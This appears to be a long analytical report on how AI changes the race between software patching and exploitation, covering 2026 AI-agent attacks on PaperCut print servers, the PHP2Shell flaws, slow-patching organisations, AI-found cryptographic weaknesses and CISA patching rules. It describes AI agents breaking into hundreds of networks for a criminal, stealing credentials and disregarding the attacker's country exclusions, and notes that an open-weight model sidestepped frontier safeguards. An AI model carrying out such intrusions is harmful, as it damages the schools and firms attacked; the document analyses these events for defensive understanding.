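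Open-source projects are especially exposed because much of their work happens in public. Volunteers discuss problems on open mailing lists, and a fix may be visible in the code before a new version is ready. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy proposes writing security fixes in private, releasing new versions continuously, and blocking attacks at the network level until owners can update. The first two measures shorten the time between the first public hint of a flaw and the release of its fix, but they do little for an owner who installs updates once a quarter.

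Madhavapeddy described a single flaw, and nobody has published how often an agent succeeds when given only a rumour of one. Even if it failed nine times out of ten, the maintainers of a popular program would have reason to worry, because many people can try at once and each attempt costs little to run.

### The race between patching and exploitation

Lohn and Jackson's model of this race combines three delays:

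- **Writing the patch.** About 80% of flaws have a patch by the day of disclosure, and about 80% of the rest get one within two months.
- **Writing the exploit.** About half of flaws have an exploit within 50 days.
- **Installing the patch.** After 100 days, only about half of machines have the patch for half of the flaws.

The model assumes that an exploit spreads instantly once it exists. Eliminating the delay in writing patches would lower the peak share of machines exposed to a working exploit by about 13% and the share on day 100 by about 20%. Installing patches five times as fast would lower the peak by about 25%. The paper gives the day-100 reduction as "400 percent", but a share cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure probably means that exposure would be five times as high without the faster installation, which is a fall of 80%. Faster installation would then be about four times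 as effective on day 100 as instant patch-writing, not twenty times as stated in the paper.

A simplified version shows how the result depends on the day. Suppose that every flaw has a patch on day 0, that half of the flaws without an exploit acquire one every e days, and that half of the unpatched machines receive the patch every h days. The exposed proportion is

E(t) = (1 − 2^(−t/e)) × 2^(−t/h).

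The first factor is the chance that an exploit exists, and the second is the exposed share S(t). Setting e to 50 and h to 100 roughly matches Lohn and Jackson's inputs.

| Scenario | Exposed on day 5 | Exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Delays as in the 2022 model | 6% | 38% |
| Instant exploits | 97% | 50% |
| Installation five times as fast | 6% | 2% |
| Both | 84% | 3% |

Installation speed matters far more than exploit-writing speed by day 100, but far less on day 5, when even fivefold faster installation leaves 84% of machines exposed to an instant exploit. The percentages are illustrative, because real patching has a long tail and would not cut exposure to near 2% so quickly. But they show that Lohn and Jackson's advice to prioritise installation rests partly on their choice of a distant date.

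Several of the model's inputs are out of date. The 50-day figure for exploits comes from collections published by 2017, when people wrote exploits by hand, and AI can now write them in hours for at least some flaws. The installation delay comes from Nappa and colleagues' study of desktop programs, published in 2015. Qualys's records now imply a half-life of about 17 days for flaws on CISA's list, but some instances stay unpatched much longer, so a current curve would fall faster at first and then flatten. Owners have most reason to patch these flaws, however, so the half-life for others is probably longer.

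The figure of 80% of flaws having a patch on disclosure may still be roughly right, because makers continue to hold back announcements until a patch is ready. But the race between attackers and defenders no longer necessarily begins at disclosure. In Madhavapeddy's case it began with a rumour, when there was no public patch and the exposed share was 100%.

The model also treats each flaw separately, so a patch takes as long to write when a maintainer has one report as when they have a hundred. That was a reasonable simplification in 2022, but more than 4,000 reported flaws are now waiting for a fix, and how long a patch takes depends on the length of the queue. Lohn and Jackson found little benefit in writing patches faster because most flaws already had a patch when they were disclosed, but for open-source software that benefit could now be considerably larger.

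## AI-run attacks on unpatched servers in 2026

In a theoretical model, attackers can use an exploit as soon as it exists. Two episodes from autumn 2026 show how quickly real attackers acted. In the first, AI agents broke into hundreds of print-management servers within a week of a patch's release. In the second, flaws in a programming language used by most websites caused worldwide alarm but led to far fewer known break-ins.

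### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools, universities and companies use to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 it released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting as zero-days, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. A second attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started only after the patches came out. GreyNoise traced this second campaign almost minute by minute.

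| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | the attacker starts work |
| 31 August, 18:39 | first break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | the main campaign begins |
| 1 September, 23:12 | more than 223 servers entered so far |
| 2 September, 15:45 | last recorded break-in |

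The first break-in came less than four hours after the attacker started. The next morning, AI agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end, they had entered at least 440 servers in 48 countries, which GreyNoise could link to 395 named organisations. Almost half of the servers, 204, were in education, probably because many PaperCut customers are in education.

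An office that works Monday to Friday had only two full working days between the day of the advisory and the main campaign, or one in England, where that Monday was a bank holiday. In the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only a third of British businesses had a policy of patching within two weeks, and even an organisation that followed such a policy could have lost its server.

The attacker gained full control of the network at 12 victims, about 3% of the named organisations. (The count may be off by one, because GreyNoise's timeline records the first such case in Australia, but its breakdown by country shows none there.) The low share does not show that the other 97% defended themselves successfully, because the attacker stole login details from 280 of the 440 servers and left many victims alone for days after breaking in. Where it gained full control, it needed between 5 and 144 minutes.

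A web firewall, which filters requests before they reach a server, blocked at least one attempt on 1 September. GreyNoise reasonably takes this as evidence that ordinary hardening still matters against AI-run attacks, but one blocked attempt does not show how often such a firewall would succeed, especially as the attacker had plenty of easier targets.

### What the AI contributed

The most quoted figure, 11 organisations in 26 seconds, is the weakest evidence of what AI added, because once an exploit works, an ordinary program can run it against many servers at once. The Slammer worm, which used no AI, reached tens of thousands of machines within ten minutes in 2003.

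The four hours of preparation are more impressive, even though the attacker had an advisory and a patch to work from, unlike the specialists in RAND's study, and others had already shown that exploitation was possible. In 2008, exploit code for the Conficker flaw was public within four days of its patch. An expert team could probably have attacked PaperCut servers in the same week, though perhaps not on the same afternoon.

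AI seems to have supplied labour more than new ideas. Expert teams would have found it much harder to work inside so many networks at once, because each network is different and taking control of one normally requires somebody to look around and decide what to try next. At the speeds GreyNoise recorded, pursuing all 440 break-ins to full control would have taken one person between 37 and 1,056 hours. The attacker ran hundreds of agents in parallel, which gained full control of eight networks in the first hour.

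GreyNoise's researchers told SC Media that the agents did the "overwhelming majority" of the tasks on their own, with a handful of human interruptions. It is still unclear how much the person running the agents contributed. GreyNoise had linked the same internet address to attacks on other companies' products since early July, so that person was probably not a beginner. Nobody ran the same campaign without AI for comparison, and a novice with the same agents might have done much worse.

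The attacker also failed to use most of the access the agents had gained. Chauvin's argument about unused flaws suggests that only a shortage of labour holds attackers back. If so, an attacker with hundreds of agents should have followed up more than a few break-ins. The attacker may have planned to sell the access, or may have run into a limit that agents do not remove, such as deciding which victims are worth pursuing. GreyNoise does not know whether the attacker eventually meant to steal data or deploy ransomware.

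The agents also did not follow instructions reliably. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, but they entered at least 20 servers in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. Such mistakes are a drawback of automation for criminals who avoid certain countries because they fear the local police.

The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the safeguards on leading American models did not stop the campaign. Lyptus estimated that open-weight models were still a few weeks short of matching Claude Mythos Preview, so the attacker probably used a weaker model. The PaperCut campaign therefore narrowed the frontier-to-field gap without any advance at the frontier, by applying an existing skill to servers whose owners had not yet installed a patch.

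### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Developers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, had seen signs of one of the two flaws two years before they fixed it. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the problem in 2024 while repairing something that outside auditors had found. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The foundation, a non-profit that pays for much of PHP's development, calls the delay a "structural failure".

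The security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August it reported that an outsider could use the flaw to run commands on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The matching reports are weaker evidence than they seem that attackers could easily have found the problem too. Calif was working under an OpenAI programme, so both were examining the same code at the same time.

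The maintainers took 71 days from Calif's report to release a public fix. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that they arranged for the largest web-hosting companies to receive patches early during that time. The arrangement lasted until about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. The foundation had been aiming for a release two days later, but brought it forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

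At least one person may have known about the flaws before the leak. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's report that one of its decoy servers recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October, four days before the patch. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides users' addresses. Amazon recorded more attempts, apparently by several attackers, between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC on 21 October, hours before the patch. Amazon did not know how the first attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real system.

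Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Sharing details with fewer companies during future embargoes would help against theft, but secrecy would have little effect if the attackers found the flaws with their own AI tools. In that case, only a faster fix could have reduced the danger. Amazon identified an attacker largely from the disguised address and the choice of target, so the activity may instead have come from a curious researcher using the same anonymising service.

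### How many servers received the fix

Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. This stopped attacks as effectively as a patch, but it also stopped everything else the sites did. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many administrators first had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed correctly.

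On 22 October, one day after the patch, the internet-scanning firm Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed version (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). About 98% were therefore still exposed. A patch half-life of 17 days, roughly what Qualys's records imply for known exploited flaws, would have left 96% exposed at that point, so the count is not surprisingly high despite the news coverage.

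The true share was probably somewhat lower than 98%. Linux suppliers often add a security fix to an older version of a program without changing its visible version number, so a scan would count the patched server as exposed. A web host can also filter out attacks before it updates. However, the foundation released fixes for only four recent series of PHP, and Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers ran outdated versions. Their owners needed a larger upgrade, which they were unlikely to finish within a day.

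### Why mass exploitation did not follow

By the morning of 26 October, one research group's decoys and monitors had recorded over 50,000 attack requests from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts by 28 October but only two confirmed successes, both from a single address and against GreyNoise's own deliberately vulnerable sensors. A day later, GreyNoise had counted at least six successes, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026).

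Two successes in 209,276 attempts does not give a success rate for attacks on real websites, partly because many requests used exploits that could not work anywhere. An exploit specialist at VulnCheck called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional". A decoy can also be easier to exploit than a normal server. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successes, but acknowledged setting up the decoy in an unusually favourable way.

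Some early reports of successful attacks were wrong. The security firm Sophos retracted one within days. Unit 42 withdrew a statement linking an intrusion at a European government agency to the PHP flaws because it could not confirm how the attacker had got in.

The most serious report of actual victims is *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), from the security company Dream. It describes a suspected Chinese campaign that took over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and used them to reach a government-affiliated network. Dream found the traces on 25 October, so the break-ins happened no more than four days after the patch. The attacker had AI software installed, but this is weak evidence about how much of the work AI did, because security researchers routinely have such software too.

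Whittaker had expected a wave of mass break-ins but judged by 30 October that the world had largely avoided one, both because the flaws were hard to exploit and because the early patches for large hosts worked. The difficulty of exploiting the flaws explains more, since about 98% of the services Censys counted still appeared to be exposed on 22 October, when attackers were already trying to exploit them. If the exploits then in circulation had worked on ordinary servers, attackers would have had millions of targets. However, the early patches may have mattered more than the 98% figure suggests if Censys could not detect the hosts' protection.

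Much of the difficulty came from a standard protection that randomly rearranges a program's memory, so an exploit cannot rely on finding things in the same place on every server. It protected owners who had never heard of the flaws, much as Windows XP's default firewall had done against worms. But a specialist interviewed by Greig called the quiet first days "borrowed time". VulnCheck had already found a way around the protection, and the security firm Trail of Bits said it had a private exploit that worked on normally configured servers.

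On 26 October CISA added the flaws to its list and gave US federal agencies three days to install the patches. In December people still disagreed about whether the overall response had been excessive, and Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* if the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The small number of victims does not settle the question, because on 21 October nobody could know how long attackers would need to produce a reliable exploit.

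### Comparing 2026 with Blaster

| Case | From patch to large-scale attack | Computers known to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Blaster, 2003 | 26 days | at least 100,000 |
| PaperCut, 2026 | 5 days | at least 440 |
| PHP, 2026 | none known by 30 October | 25, not counting decoys |

At an ordinary patching pace, where the number of exposed machines halves every 17 days, 82% would still be exposed on day 5 and 35% on day 26. That 21-day difference can't all be attributed to AI, because nobody knows how much of Blaster's delay was working time. The PaperCut attacker started four days after the advisory and reached the main campaign in less than 18 hours. An attacker who started on the day of the patch could therefore have launched the campaign the next day, when about 96% of machines would still have been exposed.

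The two attacks also spread differently. Blaster spread by itself, accelerating at first, and no one could call it off. The PaperCut agents worked from a list of targets and were fastest at the start, compromising 78 organisations in the first hour and then about a dozen servers an hour for the next 30 hours. Defenders can stop a directed campaign by blocking or seizing a few machines that the attacker controls, but to stop a worm they have to deal with every infected computer.

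The number of victims is a poor guide to which attack was more capable, because Blaster exploited a flaw in several versions of Windows, while PaperCut sells a specialised product to a much smaller market. It is unknown whether attackers entered a larger share of unpatched PaperCut servers than Blaster did of unpatched Windows computers, because nobody has published how many PaperCut servers were unpatched on 1 September.

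PHP would have been a closer match for the old worms, because its flaws affected tens of millions of services that accept connections from strangers. It is also where AI-assisted attackers achieved least relative to the number of available targets. Exploiting a flaw quickly in a test or on a decoy is easier than exploiting it reliably on millions of servers with different settings.

### Attacks nobody noticed

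Researchers know so much about the PaperCut campaign partly because the attacker was careless. SC Media reports that a second security firm, Blackpoint, recovered files from a directory the attacker had left exposed on the internet. More careful attackers do not leave such evidence, so they are less likely to appear in accounts of how criminals use AI.

Large campaigns are also easier to detect than small ones. As an illustration, if each server broken into had a 1% chance of leading an investigator to the whole campaign, independently of the others, investigators would discover 99% of campaigns against 440 servers, 22% of campaigns against 25 servers and 3% of campaigns against three. At that rate, for every campaign like the one Dream found, three or four others of the same size would have gone unnoticed. Public cases would therefore make AI-run attacks look larger and easier to detect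 than they usually are.

Unnoticed attacks would include both successful thefts from government networks and attempts in which agents achieved nothing and nobody had a reason to investigate. Counting the thefts would make field use look more advanced than it does now. But if the failures greatly outnumber the successes, agents are less reliable than the PaperCut campaign makes them appear.

A victim can notice a break-in without learning that an AI carried it out. The US high school whose network the agents took over in seven minutes could have seen that the intruder was fast, but speed alone does not prove that an AI model was involved. GreyNoise could identify the model because it had evidence from the attacker's side. Investigators who see only the victim's records will tend to miss AI involvement, while security companies that sell protection against AI attacks have an incentive to overstate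 it.

*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework, reported by Google in November 2026, that was designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them. This suggests that somebody was preparing to do routinely the kind of work done on PaperCut in one afternoon. But finding one framework does not show how many attackers use such systems or how often the exploits work, so it adds little to estimates of scale.

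The usual statistics may be slow to show this kind of change. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication ended in June, before either episode. PaperCut and PHP together would add only four flaws to such a count, and each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against three servers or 440. If AI mainly lets attackers exploit the same flaws against more victims, the number of exploited flaws could stay flat while break-ins rose.

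## Who stays behind, and whether the gap will shrink

When one attacker can work inside hundreds of networks at once, many of the extra victims will be organisations that attackers used to ignore. Average patching times are a poor guide to their safety, because the average can improve even if the slowest organisations patch no faster.

In an invented example, half of a country's machines belong to fast organisations with a patch half-life of 15 days and half to slow ones with a half-life of 60 days. AI tools then help the fast organisations cut their half-life to five days, while the slow ones change nothing.

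| Machines | Unpatched on day 30, before AI tools | Unpatched on day 30, after |
|---|---|---|
| Fast organisations | 25% | 2% |
| Slow organisations | 71% | 71% |
| All | 48% | 36% |

After the change, the overall share of exposed machines is a quarter lower, but the slow organisations own 98% of the unpatched machines, up from about 74%. An attacker who searches for unpatched machines will therefore find almost only theirs.

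### Organisations that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone argue that many trailing-edge organisations got away with weak defences because attacking them wasn't profitable. A skilled person had to choose the target, find a way in and work out what to do in an unfamiliar network. Such people were much scarcer than vulnerable companies, and many had well-paid legitimate jobs.

Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, put the attacker's choice into a simple model. If V is the attacker's gain from a successful attack, p the chance of success and C the cost of trying, the attack is worthwhile when

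pV > C.

If an attack has a 20% chance of success and takes 20 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, it is profitable only when the victim is worth more than $10,000 to the attacker. If an AI agent can do the same work for $168, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on the Zero Energy range, any victim worth more than $840 becomes a target, even if its defences have not got worse.

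Worms cost attackers very little per victim long before AI. Murphy and Stone put WannaCry's ransom income at about $250,000, or roughly a dollar per affected computer, and nobody would break into computers by hand for that. But a worm repeats the same steps everywhere, while AI agents can also do the parts of an attack that differ between networks, which used to need a person.

Murphy and Stone cite the 2025 British survey in which 32% of businesses had a two-week patching policy. That figure measures policies rather than patching speed. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, and a shop with two laptops that update themselves may patch within days without any policy, so the survey probably understates how many small firms patch quickly. It could overstate how well large firms patch, because a company can have a policy and still leave a server unpatched.

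On 6 March 2017 the Apache project announced a flaw in Struts, software for building web applications. The US government alerted Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. Staff passed the warning around the company and within days believed they had finished patching, but they had overlooked one old web application. Intruders began exploiting it on 13 May, and Equifax took about eleven weeks to notice. By then the intruders had copied records on some 148 million Americans.

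Equifax was a large company that knew about its weaknesses. Years earlier, an audit had found eight deficiencies in its patch management and recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company had not carried out the recommendations. Nearly all its known systems were safe from the Struts flaw within a week, so its typical patching speed would have looked excellent, but one forgotten system mattered more than all the others.

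Companies tend to raise their security spending sharply after an attack, according to Murphy and Stone, so more frequent attacks might eventually make slow organisations faster. The WannaCry outbreak is a discouraging precedent, because NotPetya still infected unpatched machines six weeks later. Organisations also have less reason to prevent break-ins when much of the damage falls on other people. Equifax agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation, less than three dollars for each person whose records it lost.

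Cheaper attacks may not cause proportionally more damage. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign took full control of only 12 networks out of hundreds, so labour was apparently not the only constraint. Criminals also have to collect ransoms, launder money and avoid arrest. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make arrest less likely, because investigators identify attackers partly by habits such as reused tools and working hours, and AI agents have fewer such habits. Yet the PaperCut attacker left a directory of files open to the internet, which suggests that automation also creates new opportunities for mistakes.

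### Equipment that gets no updates

Some owners could not patch quickly even if they wanted to. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) lists industrial systems, medical devices, old hospital hardware, satellites and weapons among the equipment that ordinary computer defences do not cover. Company defences usually do not cover home routers, smart appliances and baby monitors either.

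In a factory or hospital, an update can interrupt work that people depend on, so staff delay it until they have tested it and found a time to install it. Potter and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. Many people don't know that their home router needs updates, and its maker may have stopped issuing them.

If no patch exists, the exposed share falls only as owners replace the equipment. If they replaced a tenth of the remaining devices each year, half would still be in use after six and a half years. The patch half-life of about 17 days implied by Qualys's recent records does not apply to such devices.

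AI-assisted discovery loses most of its defensive value for discontinued equipment. A defender who finds a flaw in a discontinued router cannot fix it and can only warn people to throw the router away, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it for years. Attackers often use home devices to relay attacks on other people, so the router's owner may not be harmed and has little reason to replace it.

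AI tools that watch for intruders could protect some of this equipment without a patch, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no standard way to check their quality. Operators in critical sectors are therefore slow to adopt them. Attackers can manage with an unreliable tool because a failed attempt usually does them little harm, but a defensive tool that wrongly disconnects a machine could stop a production line or interrupt treatment.

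### Replacing weak cryptography

Programs use cryptographic algorithms to keep messages secret and to check who sent them. An ordinary patch can fix a program that applies a sound algorithm incorrectly. But if the algorithm itself is weak, every product that relies on it has to move to another algorithm, and two computers can switch only when both support the replacement.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. According to the statement, the public faces no immediate threat, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Replacement algorithms therefore already exist, but putting them into use is slow.

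Both companies brought their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. They know more about the problem than almost anyone and have large engineering staffs, yet they have allowed themselves up to seven months. A hospital or local council will probably take much longer, and some old devices lack the memory for the new algorithms or cannot receive them.

Others may repeat the discovery before then. Two companies made it separately, which suggests that it did not depend on one lucky idea. If freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about six months, as Lyptus estimated, outsiders could have comparable models by the middle of 2027. They would still need to know where to look, and the companies' researchers may have contributed expertise that the models lacked.

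Switching algorithms late can also do harm that patching late does not. Someone who records encrypted messages now may be able to read them years later, and changing the algorithm in 2028 would not protect messages sent in 2026. Many devices use digital signatures, a form of cryptography, to check that an update comes from the device's maker. If the weaknesses affect those signatures, attackers might forge updates. Neither danger is certain, because both depend on which algorithms are weak.

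### Forecasts of the balance

Several forecasters expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later, but for different reasons. Healey's reason comes from experience. In January 2003 Healey worked in security at an investment bank that disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched the flaw that the Slammer worm had exploited. The bank's capable security team made little difference, because the flaws that the worms exploited were in Microsoft's software. Healey cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion of losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars.

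Healey expects those conditions to return, as AI finds tens of thousands of flaws and owners fail to keep up. The damage would then clear away old software, like a forest fire, and leave systems whose flaws defenders had found and removed. It is unclear how long this would take, though Healey writes of "years of hell".

The forecast's reasoning is stronger than its statistics. Healey writes that the delay before exploitation fell from ten months to three hours in five years. These figures resemble the Zero Day Clock's and share the weakness of its early data. The 243 days Healey gives for patching is an average, so a minority of very slow repairs can raise it substantially. The old worms also needed many similar machines with the same unpatched flaw. The PHP flaws of October 2026 came close to meeting that condition, but memory protection and early patches for large hosts helped to prevent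 mass break-ins. PaperCut fits Healey's forecast better, though on a much smaller scale.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, gave a more general reason in 2019. As Murphy and Stone summarise their argument, further investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed system has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find them all.

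A simplified model shows the turning point. Suppose that a program has n flaws and that the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is

np(1 − p).

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
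|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them. After that, the defender benefits. But one flaw can be enough for a break-in, and even when each side finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker will probably still have one that the defender missed. The number of usable flaws can therefore fall for a long time before the program becomes hard to attack.

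The model also assumes that finding a flaw removes it and that new versions of a program introduce no new flaws. Murphy and Stone mainly object that the argument presumes a defender who invests at all. If the defender finds nothing, the number of flaws the attacker can use is np, which only increases as AI improves. Trailing-edge organisations may never reach the turning point by their own efforts, though they can benefit when their suppliers reach it.

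It also matters whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they use similar models, their discoveries may overlap heavily, and a defender who searches first would remove most of the flaws the attacker would have found. Potter and colleagues suggest that randomness in AI systems may instead lead two searches of the same program to different flaws. Repeated searches of one program with one model would show how large the overlap is.

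Potter and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners in AI and security. Respondents expected AI to favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. These percentages summarise opinions, so they cannot be converted into a number of extra break-ins or days of patching delay.

The decline over time is more informative than the exact values. Potter et al. emailed the survey to colleagues and asked them to pass it on, which tends to produce a sample of people who know each other and may think alike. Of the 129 people who opened the survey, 34 completed it, and no question had more than 46 answers. That is too few to distinguish 0.46% from a modest advantage for either side. A result near zero could also mean that some respondents expected attackers to be well ahead in ten years and others expected defenders to be.

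The same experts rated AI's current usefulness at 3.2 out of 5 for attacking computer systems and 2.7 for defending them. Among the defensive tasks, they expected AI to help least with deploying fixes, the step where trailing-edge organisations have the most trouble. The survey dates from 2025, before the models that broke into AISI's hardened networks, so the experts may have underestimated how soon both sides would improve.

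According to Healey, the academics Jon Lindsay and Lennart Maschmeyer stress the role of deception in serious operations, which is a reason to expect limits on attackers. A spy who wants particular documents from a well-defended organisation may have to stay inside its network for months without arousing suspicion. Healey agrees that this will remain difficult even with AI, but thinks common flaws will matter more for most victims in the near term.

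"Deception" here covers both fooling people briefly and staying hidden in a network. AI is better at the first, and is already useful for it. Potter and colleagues' respondents rated its effectiveness at impersonation 4.5 out of 5. They gave 3.0 for gaining access and keeping remote control of a system, the lowest rating of any stage of an attack. Potter and colleagues also found no test of how well AI could remain in a network and evade detection. AISI's later ranges did not test this either, because nobody was watching the networks. The argument therefore has some support for long espionage operations, but it is little reassurance for a school whose network an attacker can enter and leave in minutes.

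The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), written by experts advising the US government, also predicts that near-term advances will favour attackers, because AI shortens important stages of an attack. A summary, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, describes how the advantage could later shift to defenders if they searched their systems, patched them and watched for intruders continuously, rather than checking from time to time. Well-staffed organisations could do this, so the advantage could shift for them while others fall further behind.

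The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, was more positive about the recent past, judging that AI had on balance helped defenders so far by letting them do more work and respond in real time. It warned that this might not last, partly because the rising cost of running the best models could favour rich attackers who choose valuable targets. The events of 2026 point to a different danger for most organisations. The PaperCut campaign used a cheap model, and its victims included schools.

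In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) does not give a single answer on which side AI will favour. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. Small organisations cannot afford large or highly skilled security teams, so a forecast about defenders in general could be wrong for a dental practice even if it is right for Google.

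### Which delay each remedy shortens

| Remedy | What it shortens or reduces | Where it helps least |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to AI for software makers | time until the maker finds and fixes a flaw | owners who do not install the patch |
| Automatic updates and hosted services | time from patch to installation | equipment that cannot be interrupted |
| Official deadlines | time from a warning to installation | organisations that the rules do not cover |
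| Shielding | number of machines an attacker can reach | servers that must accept outside connections |
| Safer code | number of flaws | owners who keep old products |

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on early access. It compares 13 large American organisations in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not use Claude Mythos Preview. Relative to those firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

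Mosk also found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures double and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the share falls to 0.7%, so most of the apparent improvement could come from the larger number of disclosures.

The extra discoveries may still be useful. In the simplified model above, a maker that finds 12% of its flaws instead of 5% leaves the attacker only about 7% fewer flaws. Such a change would be hard to detect when attackers exploit so few. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic chose which firms to include, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. Mosk obtained similar results for exploitation when comparing the Glasswing firms with large firms outside China.

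Restricted access to the model creates a new gap between software makers, because customers of the excluded firms rely on code that it has not searched. Independent researchers partly made up for this. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other makers' code. Mosk's data do not cover patch installation. If a supplier discloses twice as many flaws, an owner who is already behind may just have more patches to install.

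Automatic updates shorten that later delay. They suit laptops and phones better than hospital equipment, because a failed update on a laptop or phone is usually just a nuisance. An organisation without security staff can also move its email or website to a large provider and benefit from the provider's patching, as Verio's customers did in 2002. Healey expects AI-run defences to help mainly the richest and most capable organisations and those protected by large companies' services.

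Healey warns that many countries may have to rely on a few American or Chinese companies for this protection, and that politics could interrupt the service. In 2026 the US government briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Central distribution can also spread an attack, as it did when NotPetya's first victims received the worm in a software update.

Official deadlines are useful where an organisation could patch quickly but has other priorities. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws fast and lets them defer low-risk ones. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* lists four conditions for the shortest deadline:

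- The affected system is exposed to the internet.
- The flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.
- An attacker can fully automate the exploitation.
- Success gives the attacker control of the system.

On the last condition, CISA distinguishes full from partial control. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) says the three-day limit applies to full control. Less dangerous flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, and the least serious can wait for the next system upgrade. At one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Paubox. The rules therefore direct limited staff time to the most dangerous flaws.

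Agencies handling a flaw with a three-day deadline must also check whether anyone has already exploited it, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, by the law firm Wiley. A patch alone would not remove an intruder. Wiley calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a patch or some other protection already exists.

The large AI-run campaign had not yet begun three days after PaperCut released its patch, so a three-day deadline counted from the patch would have protected those who met it. But CISA's three-day limit starts only when it adds a flaw to its list. It listed the PHP flaws five days after the patch, so the limit expired eight days after the patch and twelve days after Amazon's decoy recorded the first attempted attack. The directive also does not bind private companies, schools or hospitals. Agencies had 180 days, until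 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so nobody can yet judge the results.

Where patching is impossible or too slow, an owner can shield a machine by disconnecting it from the internet or allowing only a few trusted computers to contact it. If r is the share of affected machines that an attacker can reach, the share open to attack is

r × S(t).

If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 17 days, 96% are still unpatched after one day. Putting four-fifths of the machines out of attackers' reach beforehand lowers the share open to attack to 19%. To get down to 19% in a day by patching alone, owners would have to patch half of the remaining machines about every ten hours.

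Shielding works against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, and it suits industrial controllers and medical devices that only a few computers need to contact. It is much less useful for a public website. It can also fail if an intruder uses a stolen password to get into one of the trusted computers, so organisations still need somebody to watch for unusual activity inside the network. They also need to know what equipment they own, which Equifax did not.

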